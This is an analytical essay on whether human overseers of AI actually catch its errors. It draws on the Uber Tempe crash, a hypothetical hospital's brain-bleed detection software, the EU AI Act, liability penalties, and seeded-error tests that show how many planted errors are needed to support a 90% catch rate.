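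The specialists also disagree about what an attentive operator could have done. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and concluded that this was probably enough. Green, in *Death By Uber Part 2*, criticises a similar finding by the police because it applied data on ordinary drivers to someone supervising automation. The criticism has some force, because the mean take-over time in experiments is 2.72 seconds, within the NTSB's range, and those drivers had a signal telling them to take over. An attentive operator might well have saved Herzberg, but this is far from certain. The prosecutor who cleared Uber had asked for an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen.

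Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019). The family received compensation, but the settlement did not determine whether Uber had been careless to remove the second operator or rely on her replacement.

A legal compliance check before the crash would have covered little. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test cars with a person inside. No federal standard required Volvo's braking, so switching it off did not breach one. *What's my role?* (2024), in its analysis of who held which responsibilities before the crash, notes that even a safety assessment was voluntary.

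Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the assessments use "responsible" in different senses. *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* (Ryan, Porter and Fearnley, 2025) separates causal, role, legal and moral responsibility. Vasquez's role was to watch the road. Her inattention and Uber's design decisions both helped cause the death. Her guilty plea settled her criminal liability, but not how much of the moral blame she deserved.

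### A complete file and a low catch rate

Uber would have done well on a checklist of safeguards. Its operators had three weeks of training, with a written test and a driving test. It banned phones, installed cameras, told operators to keep their hands above the wheel and gave them a knob that disengaged the system. In the eleven months to February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. But supervisors usually checked the video only after somebody reported a possible violation. Nobody had reported Vasquez, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her videos.

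Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that this problem is built into Article 14 of the AI Act, because outsiders can observe procedures, such as who received training, but not whether overseers are able to override the system. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, cites a study of 40 clinicians diagnosing knee injuries in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI.

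In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to organisations that use the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe. They suggest asking what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence there is of that effect.

A compliance officer can reasonably object to judging oversight by its catch rate, the share of AI errors that human reviewers catch. The law has to set duties that an organisation can plan for and an inspector can check before anyone is hurt. A catch rate depends on which errors the testers plant, and a small clinic may see too few AI errors to measure one. If regulators punished low rates, organisations would also have a reason to plant errors that are easy to catch.

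These are reasons to keep procedures, but a procedure still isn't evidence that overseers catch errors. Bauer also goes too far in suggesting that outsiders can observe only procedures, since a regulator could ask for a seeded-error test like the hospital's. Much of this conflict is about the word "effective". To the lawyer it may mean that radiologists have the means to override the AI, and to the human-factors specialist that they notice when they should, so both can be right about the same hospital. The remaining factual question is how well good procedures predict high catch rates, which researchers could answer by testing overseers at hospitals with good and bad files.

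### Fear of blame and independent judgement

An overseer's review is useful only if she is willing to disagree with the AI. The mock-juror studies suggest that disagreeing can be legally risky, since people judged a radiologist most harshly when she had rejected a correct flag. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin describes a similar bind for social workers who use predictive algorithms. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the algorithm and a tragedy follows, but also for enforcing the algorithm's bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

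But fear of blame can also make people more careful, which is partly why the law penalizes carelessness. The effect on the hospital's radiologist depends on the AI's output and which mistake she fears.

| | She fears blame for a missed bleed | She fears blame for a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags the scan | Accepts the flag | Dismisses the flag |
| AI clears the scan | Looks again and reports any doubt | Accepts the all-clear |

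Patients are more likely to sue over a missed bleed than over an unnecessary second reading, so fear of a lawsuit should push the radiologist to report more possible bleeds, whatever the AI says. That fear encourages her to follow the AI only when it flags a scan. On scans the AI clears, it might even raise the hospital's catch rate, though it would also lead to more false alarms. A manager who complains about every unnecessary override would push her the other way, and may contribute more than fear of a lawsuit to the 20 bleeds that both the AI and the radiologists miss.

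This is a disagreement about facts, and there is little evidence to settle it. The mock-juror studies measured how people judge radiologists, not how radiologists behave when they expect to be judged. Researchers could tell some radiologists that they would have to justify every missed bleed and others that they would have to justify every override. They should count false alarms as well as detected bleeds.

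### When the human adds errors

When an AI improves, a human overseer who used to help can start to do more harm than good. Suppose the hospital's provider halves the number of bleeds its software misses, while radiologists still catch 60% of the misses and wrongly dismiss 2% of the correct flags.

| Bleeds per year | Current AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the AI | 950 | 975 |
| AI misses that radiologists catch | +30 | +15 |
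| Correct flags that radiologists dismiss | −19 | −19.5 |
| Found in total | 961 | 970.5 |
| Difference the radiologists make | +11 | −4.5 |

The hospital finds more bleeds than before, but it would find even more if nobody could dismiss a flag. Wilson and colleagues give a similar warning, citing the 2024 review of human-AI combinations, which found performance losses where the AI outperformed people. A safety engineer who counted only missed bleeds would take the decision away from the radiologists.

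Keeping a decision for a human can remove protection that a machine would have provided. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software delayed braking for a second, partly to let the operator take control, but she did not. In Volvo's simulation of the crash, automatic braking began 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact and usually prevented the collision.

The table omits that radiologists also dismiss many of the AI's 450 false flags and may notice faults that nobody foresaw. Someone may also object that a person should not lose a job or a loan unless another person has considered the case and can be asked to reconsider it, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes. This objection is less persuasive for head scans, where the patient mostly wants the right diagnosis and may never speak to the radiologist.

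The law allows some compromise. Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risks and autonomy, so a person does not have to approve every output. The hospital could let radiologists add bleeds that the AI missed but require a second opinion before anyone dismisses a flag. A car could brake by itself in an emergency, and people could review its behaviour afterwards.

If such a compromise still leads to additional deaths, the remaining disagreement is about values. An engineer can estimate that having a human decide leads to 4.5 extra missed bleeds a year, but cannot determine from that estimate whether human control is worth the additional missed bleeds.

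### Penalties and scapegoats

Ordinary compensation may be too small to make a company pay for good oversight, because many victims never discover or prove what went wrong. Suppose only a quarter of the hospital's 20 patients with undetected bleeds win compensation, at 50,000 euros each. The hospital then pays 250,000 euros for losses of a million. The second reading would cost 172,000 euros a year and prevent losses of 500,000, but it would reduce the hospital's compensation payments by only 125,000, so the hospital would save money by not doing it.

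If the hospital had to pay four times the loss to each patient who proves a claim, the second reading would save it 500,000 euros and be well worth buying. In general, if victims can prove a share θ of the harm, the payment has to be 1/θ times the loss.

Bauer applies this reasoning to contracts in which an AI provider promises to pay its client if the service fails. A large promise can show that the provider really keeps people who can step in, because a provider without them could not afford to make it. Using the same AI model to check the work as to produce it makes failures harder to prove, since the checker tends to share the producer's errors. The smallest payment that works, as a multiple of the client's loss, is

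*m* = 1 / [θ₀ × (1 − *s*)]

where θ₀ is the chance of proving a failure without shared errors and *s* is the proportion by which shared errors reduce that chance. If θ₀ is 0.6 and *s* is 0.25, the provider has to promise about 2.2 times the loss.

Courts may refuse to enforce a provider's promise to pay more than the client's loss. English courts can enforce it if the client has a legitimate interest in more than compensation. Bauer's model assumes that courts will recognise this interest only where clients can already tell good providers from bad ones by the size of their promises, which clients cannot do unless courts enforce those promises. Under some conditions, the market can therefore settle either with large promises or without them. If insurers withdraw cover for long enough, large promises can disappear and may not return when the cover does. The model is calibrated on legal sources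 rather than observed behaviour, and Bauer knows of no court that has yet recognised an interest in keeping human capability. Because the model concerns contractual penalties, it does not show that larger regulatory fines would improve oversight.

A company facing heavy penalties could try to shift them onto someone else. If penalties were set at four times the loss, the hospital would owe a million euros a year. By making its radiologists or their insurers pay instead, it could save that million without detecting any more bleeds, and it would save even more if penalties were higher. Htin calls a person who takes on liability in this way a "liability sponge", an idea close to the moral crumple zone, and gives Vasquez as an example. Wilson and colleagues add that the proposed AI Liability Directive excluded systems in which a human played a role, which would have given companies a reason to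 claim that a human did.

Htin responds by placing the duties on organisations. A deployer would be negligent if it gave someone an oversight task without designing the work around human abilities and training that person for the system's failures. After an unexplained harm, a court would presume that the developer was negligent unless the developer showed that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. The deployer and developer would both have to monitor the system and report failures. The duty to train people for failures is promising, but the developer's defence brings back the problem of the complete file, because a company could document every step of a standard and still sell a system that nobody can oversee.

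Htin also argues that a regulator who requires a task people cannot reliably perform in effect requires them to breach their duty. That argument only partly fits the Tempe crash. The NTSB described Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of complacency, but called her longest look away from the road, which lasted 26.5 seconds, deliberate. She could have left the phone in her bag. She would have had less reason to do so if Uber alone faced penalties, and Uber would have had less reason to watch its cameras if she alone faced them.

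Uber's changes after the crash suggest that pressure on the company mattered more than punishing Vasquez, the operator. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it used two operators, a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, and Volvo's automatic braking. Prosecutors did not charge Vasquez until 21 months later, so the charge cannot have caused these changes. When Uber made them, Arizona had suspended its testing, the press was covering the case, and prosecutors had not yet cleared the company. One crash is not enough to tell which of these pressures worked, or whether Uber would have made the changes anyway.

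How companies respond to penalties is a factual question that researchers could study by comparing what companies spend on oversight before and after penalties rise. But the professions also have different goals. A prosecutor seeks a punishment that the defendant deserves, while the NTSB seeks to prevent the next crash and does not assign blame. Federal law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Two people could accept all 19 of the NTSB's findings on Tempe and still disagree about whether Vasquez's sentence was fair.

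## How the four assessments can be combined

The four professions can disagree about who deserves blame for a failure, as they did over the Tempe crash, and still contribute to one argument about a system. Someone who says that the hospital's software is trustworthy because a radiologist oversees it relies on at least seven premises:

1. The hospital knows the main ways in which the AI and its users can cause harm.
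2. The radiologist can detect the AI's errors.
3. She can act in time.
4. The remaining risk is acceptable.
5. The people who answer for a failure have the power to prevent it.
6. The provider and the hospital meet their legal duties.
7. Patients keep a say in what happens to them.

The conclusion holds only if all seven premises are true. Good paperwork under the sixth premise can't make up for a false second one, and a high catch rate does not give patients a say.

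### The argument, one premise at a time

Safety engineers can support the first premise with a hazard analysis. At the hospital, it would cover bleeds that the AI misses, correct flags that radiologists dismiss, and changes such as a new scanner whose images differ from those the AI was trained on. The analysis will be incomplete because nobody can list every way a trained model might fail. The hospital can, however, use the software only on the kinds of scan that somebody has tested and investigate every unexpected result, which makes the premise narrower and easier to defend.

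Human-factors specialists can support the second premise with a seeded-error test, which hides known AI errors among ordinary cases. They have to show that radiologists do not perform better in the test than on a normal night. For the third premise, they also need to know when each warning reached the ward. If three of the 30 warnings a year come too late, the safety engineer should use 23 unprotected patients in the risk calculation instead of 20. The two professions can avoid using different figures by agreeing beforehand that a late warning counts as a miss.

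Engineers can estimate the remaining risk, but they can't decide alone that it is acceptable. The hospital chose its limit of 5 undetected bleeds a year without involving the patients who bear that risk. Habli and colleagues want a safety case to explain how affected people, or representatives such as regulators, can understand and accept its trade-offs. The hospital could show a patients' panel its limit and what lowering it would require.

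A liability analyst can test the fifth premise by listing what each person is held responsible for and what that person can change. The analyst must address the objection that the radiologist is a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures she had little control over. If her contract holds her responsible for every missed bleed while her managers decide how many scans she reads, the premise is false. The fifth premise also depends on the second and third, because nobody can act on a bleed they could not have seen.

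Lawyers can support the sixth premise, but they have to explain why a complete file should matter much when the measured catch rate is 60%. They can support the seventh only where the law gives people a say. The hospital's patients may have no right to an explanation under the AI Act. If so, the hospital would have to offer notice and a second opinion voluntarily, and human-factors specialists could then check whether patients understand the notice. The seventh premise is easy to neglect because none of the hospital's assessors works for the patients.

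Even if all seven premises hold, showing that the system is safe because of its overseer requires comparing its safety with and without the overseer. With a better AI, radiologists might wrongly dismiss more bleeds than they catch among those the AI missed, in which case the system would be safe despite their oversight.

### Responsibility models in a safety case

Ryan and colleagues at the University of York propose a diagram that engineers can include in a safety case as evidence for the fifth premise. Each main link states that an actor (a person, institution or AI system) is responsible, in a particular sense, for an occurrence (a decision, action or omission). Other links show relationships such as who is subordinate to whom. In this scheme, people are morally responsible if others can reasonably ask them to justify what they did, and a good justification may clear them of blame. An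 AI system can only be a cause, because it cannot answer for what it does.

The engineer draws the diagram twice, first to show who should do what. In the second version, she attaches words such as "late", "missing" or "insufficient" to the tasks, much as engineers do when looking for faults in a chemical plant. She then works out who would have contributed to the harm, who would have to justify themselves and who might be liable. In the hospital's first diagram, the software flags scans, the radiologist reads them and the managers set her workload. If the engineer writes "insufficient" beside the reading time, the second diagram shows that the managers would have to justify the workload, even though the radiologist missed the bleed.

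Ryan and colleagues also apply the method to software that predicts complications of diabetes, such as a heart attack within six months. The training records have more gaps for patients from deprived areas, so the software may work less well for them. Clinics kept those records to treat patients, and the diagram shows that nobody was responsible for making them complete enough to train an AI. Ryan and colleagues therefore give the developer a new task, compensating for the missing data. A doctor may still have to answer for a treatment that followed a wrong prediction, but she now has a reason to question the software when her patient comes from a deprived area.

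*What's my role?*, an earlier version of the work, presents this kind of early allocation as a way to keep the nearest operator from taking all the blame. This works only if the people who draw the diagram are honest, and they have a reason not to be. Ryan and colleagues note that courts may later use a safety case to establish who had which duty. A diagram showing that managers control the workload would help a hospital in court if they then reduced the workload, but hurt it if they did nothing.

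The method also does not measure how much each actor contributed. An institution can appear as a single actor, as Uber does in the York model of the Tempe crash. This hides the people inside it who made the decisions. Nobody has yet tried the models on a real system's safety case, although Ryan and colleagues say such a trial would be valuable.

### A template for describing oversight

The framework Gaube and colleagues published in 2026 includes a documentation template that all four professions could fill in together. An organisation first describes the task, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them. For each layer of oversight, it then describes the overseers' task, tools, staffing and organisation. Finally, it describes each layer's cycle of monitoring and intervention.

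Gaube and colleagues filled in the template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and head CT scans. The head-scan version includes details that a hospital could easily overlook. Calcium deposits or recent surgery can make the AI misread a scan. An outside company may read scans at night, possibly with different software. Radiologists may be unsure when they should intervene. A safety engineer could add these details to the hazard analysis, and a lawyer could use the same document to check who has authority to suspend the software.

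The completed example is much weaker evidence. It lists "safe diagnostic decisions for individual patients" as an outcome of real-time oversight, and the ability to recognise the AI's failures as one of the radiologists' competencies, but includes no measurement of either. The template's outcomes are meant to be measurable, so the hospital could enter "radiologists catch at least 90% of planted bleeds before discharge", with the date and result of the test.

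Users may also leave out any layer or item they consider irrelevant. This makes the template practical, but a hospital could skip the parts that would embarrass it. Gaube and colleagues' own trials showed that completing the template reveals risks, but they did not test whether oversight improves afterwards.

### How aviation joins safety and human factors

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is turning a similar combination into rules. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) presents four themes: assurance of the AI and its data, transparency, human oversight and human factors, and ethics. It advises authorities to consider them together "rather than as separate checklists" and warns that putting a human in the loop is not enough.

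EASA sorts AI into levels by the role people play. Level 0 automates information without any link to decisions, Level 1 assists a person, and Level 2 acts under human oversight. Level 3 acts with little or no human intervention in real time, and EASA extended its draft guidance to this level in June 2026. An authority should ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, and who remains responsible when automation is advanced.

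These questions would test claims like Kairós Aeroespacial's that "the pilot remains the decision-maker" when using its cockpit software, which helps crews compare options. Under EASA's approach, the company would need to show that a pilot with a failing engine has time to notice when the software has left out the best option.

A human check can also reduce the evidence that EASA expects about an AI tool. An aviation organisation may not need to have a tool formally qualified if it fully and independently verifies everything the tool produces. If it relies on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. This is a sensible way to connect the two assessments, but it depends heavily on the check being independent. The hospital radiologist's check would count for little by that standard, since she sees the AI's all-clear before she reads the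 scan.

EASA published its first proposed rules in November 2025, in response to the section of the AI Act that contains Article 14. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, they require a comprehensive risk assessment before an organisation seeks authorisation. They also limit how critical an AI system may be at first, and prevent safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service. According to Matt Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026), comments closed in March and the agency had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation, so it is too early to know how well the combination works.

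### A driver's immunity in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 links liability to human factors more tightly than any of these methods. Authorities may approve a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it and ready to intervene immediately, so a manufacturer cannot count a watchful driver as one of the vehicle's safeguards. The government must also set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver.

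Some approved vehicles will still need a person who can take over, called the *user-in-charge*. While the car drives itself, she is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from how it drives, such as speeding. The car can issue a *transition demand*, a request to take control within a set period, and once that period ends she can be liable as a driver again. She must be able to perceive the demand, and the period must be long enough for her to prepare and take over. The car must keep driving safely during that period and be able to cope if she does not respond.

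The length of the period is a question for human-factors specialists. Some drivers in the simulator experiments needed more than 20 seconds to resume control, so a ten-second period could leave a slow but attentive person legally responsible for a car she was not yet controlling. The car is required to cope without her, which protects other road users, but prosecuting her could still be unfair. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, so courts have not had to decide such cases.

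The hospital could not simply copy this arrangement, because a car requests help when it detects that it needs it, whereas the AI gives no warning when it misses a bleed. If the radiologist were immune unless the software requested her opinion, nobody would have the job of finding the 50 bleeds it misses. The software would then have to be safe enough without her, but 50 undetected bleeds a year is ten times the hospital's limit.

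### What 29 caught errors show

The hospital originally claimed that its radiologists catch 90% of the bleeds the AI misses. To support that claim with a new test, it would need to plant at least 29 such bleeds, and the radiologists would have to catch every one.

The number, which also applied to the alarm drills, comes from a short calculation. Radiologists with a true catch rate of 90% would catch *n* planted bleeds in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ, if the catches are independent. The hospital needs this probability to be no higher than 5%:

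0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9 = 28.4

With 28 bleeds the probability is 5.2%, and with 29 it is 4.7%. Radiologists whose true rate was below 90% would pass even less often. Here, "95% confidence" means that radiologists with a true rate of 90% or lower would pass less than 5% of the time. It does not mean a 95% chance that the true rate is above 90%, which would also depend on what the hospital had reason to believe before the test.

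All three of the other professions can use a result of 29 out of 29:

- The safety engineer can put the radiologist's probability of failure at no more than 0.1. On average, at most 5 of the AI's 50 yearly misses would then go undetected.
- The liability analyst can argue that the hospital was not careless to do without a second reading of every cleared scan, because under the Hand formula that reading pays for itself only if the catch rate is below about 86%.
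- The lawyer can file the result as evidence that people oversee the system "effectively", as Article 14 requires, and that the radiologists have the support Article 26 demands. Since the law sets no minimum rate, it supports compliance without proving it.

One miss in 29 lowers the catch rate that the result supports to about 85%. This is below the 90% the engineer needs and just below the point where omitting the second reading begins to look careless.

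Good radiologists could easily miss one. The hospital can give them a fairer chance by planting more bleeds and allowing a miss or two.

| Bleeds planted | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 90% | If it is 95% | If it is 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 23% | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 32% | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 41% | 88% |

The hospital must choose a row before the test starts. If it plans for 29 bleeds and adds more only after seeing a miss, or repeats the test until it passes, the stated confidence no longer applies. Radiologists with a true rate of 90% would have about an 18% chance of passing at least one of four separate tests.

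The conditions of the test matter as much as its size. If the hospital planted 29 bleeds over a whole year, bleeds would appear in one cleared scan in 109, compared with the usual one in 172. That is close to normal work, but the hospital would wait a year for the result. Running the test in a month would give a result sooner but make the radiologists more alert than usual. The planted scans would have to belong to fictitious patients, so that no doctor acts on them, and the bleeds in them should resemble those the AI misses.

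A safety engineer should also recognise the weakness of using one figure for three purposes. If the planted bleeds are too easy to see, the risk estimate, the negligence defence and the compliance file will all be wrong. The hospital should therefore check the figure independently, for example by counting each year the patients who return with a bleed that nobody reported.

### When the test fails

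The hospital's actual result was 60%, so the second premise is false and the argument fails. That alone doesn't justify switching the software off. If the radiologists also dismiss 2% of the correct flags, the hospital now misses 39 bleeds a year, 20 that the AI missed and 19 that it flagged. The software does more harm than good only if the radiologists would find more than 96.1% of bleeds without it, and the hospital has to measure their unaided rate before making a permanent decision.

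Suppose the unaided figure is 90%. The hospital should then keep the software, abandon the claim that its oversight is adequate, and pay for a second reading of the cleared scans straight away. This would cost 172,000 euros a year and find 10 of the 20 remaining bleeds. Ten is still twice the limit, so the hospital also has to redesign the work:

- The software hides its result until the radiologist has recorded her own reading.
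- Doctors do not discharge a patient before she has signed her report.
- A colleague gives a second opinion before anyone dismisses a flag.
- The managers reduce the number of scans per shift.

The hospital would then repeat the test. If the first reader alone passes, the hospital can reasonably stop paying for second readings. If her catch rate only rises to 80%, she still misses 10 bleeds. A second reader who finds 5 of them avoids a loss of 250,000 euros, so the hospital should keep the second reader and test the two together, counting a bleed as caught if either of them finds it in time.

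If redesign is not enough, the hospital can narrow the software's use, for example by letting it move suspicious scans to the front of the queue without displaying an all-clear for the others. Patients with a flagged bleed would still get a quicker reading, and the radiologist would receive less false reassurance, though a scan's place in the queue would still hint at the AI's assessment. Narrower use also makes sense for systems that no one can supervise in real time. Gaube and colleagues suggest that groups of interacting AI agents may need limits built in before anyone deploys them.

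The hospital bought the software, so it is not the best judge of its own failed test. Ben Green, a researcher on government use of algorithms, proposed outside review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies assign to them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look legitimate. He would replace them with institutional oversight in two stages. A government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if it was approved.

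Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, also proposes an institutional remedy. Democracies hold elections and publish records partly because officials may be incompetent or self-interested, and Laux argues that organisations should guard against the same failings in overseers. His six principles are justification, mandates that expire, collective decisions, limited powers, accountability before the courts, and transparency. A hospital that followed them might publish the catch rate and let its approval of the software lapse every year unless a new test supported it.

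Green's burden of proof seems right for a new system, because it would have stopped the hospital from relying on an unmeasured 90%. But review takes time, and patients can die because of the delay. Even with its present poor oversight, the hospital finds 961 bleeds a year, against 900 if its radiologists worked alone at 90%, so waiting six months for approval would have meant about 30 more missed bleeds. A public body could reduce that number by allowing a limited trial with second readings while it reviews the evidence. Approval would also have to cover software updates, or the hospital might end up using a version the public never approved.

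Sometimes the right decision is not to deploy a system. This would be true for the hospital if its radiologists still did better alone after the system was redesigned. The case against deployment is stronger for a recruitment system that favours men, when recruiters do not correct the bias and a fairer system is available. The employer would then lose little by rejecting the biased system.

### Objections to combining the assessments

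Gathering the evidence for the combined argument is expensive. Reading 29 extra scans at 20 euros each costs only 580 euros, but experts also have to confirm the planted bleeds, technicians have to insert them safely, and somebody has to analyse the results and repeat the work when the software changes. Langer and colleagues worry that uncertainty about compliance could discourage small businesses from using AI, and requiring seven kinds of evidence might do the same. It is reasonable to match the effort to the possible harm, so a hospital should test its overseers, but a company whose AI suggests meeting times need not.

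Small organisations have too few cases to test oversight realistically, and money can't easily solve that. A clinic with a tenth of the hospital's scans still needs 29 planted bleeds. Over a year, these would raise the rate of bleeds among its cleared scans to about one in 26, so the test would no longer resemble ordinary work. Ten clinics could pool their results, but each would then contribute about three planted bleeds. A clinic that catches only half of planted bleeds would still catch all three one time in eight, and the pooled result could hide its poor performance.

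The same problem affects groups of patients. Suppose one group accounts for a tenth of the bleeds that the AI misses, and radiologists catch only 50% of that group's bleeds and about 94% of everyone else's. The overall rate is 90%, so the hospital meets its target. A test with 29 bleeds would include about three from the smaller group. The hospital would need 29 planted bleeds from that group to support a rate of 90% for it alone.

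A safety engineer would still count these as 5 undetected bleeds a year, but to a lawyer they may be evidence of discrimination, and some would object that such a wrong should not be included in a risk calculation at all. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps, meaning that a benefit to society does not normally justify overriding them. European law is more flexible about most rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows a law to limit them if the limit is proportionate and respects their essence, but some protections, such as the ban on torture, allow no exceptions.

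Keeping the premises separate partly answers this objection. If an assessor scored each premise out of ten and averaged the scores, an excellent catch rate could hide a rights violation. Requiring every premise to hold prevents that, but it does not settle who may accept a trade-off within the fourth premise. Habli and colleagues allow representatives to accept one on behalf of the people affected, but a patient from the group with the 50% catch rate could fairly reply that no panel had the authority to accept it for her. A loan applicant rejected by a bank could make a similar objection. If she cannot contest the decision, it makes no difference to her whether the bank's reviewers catch 90% or 99% of the AI's errors.
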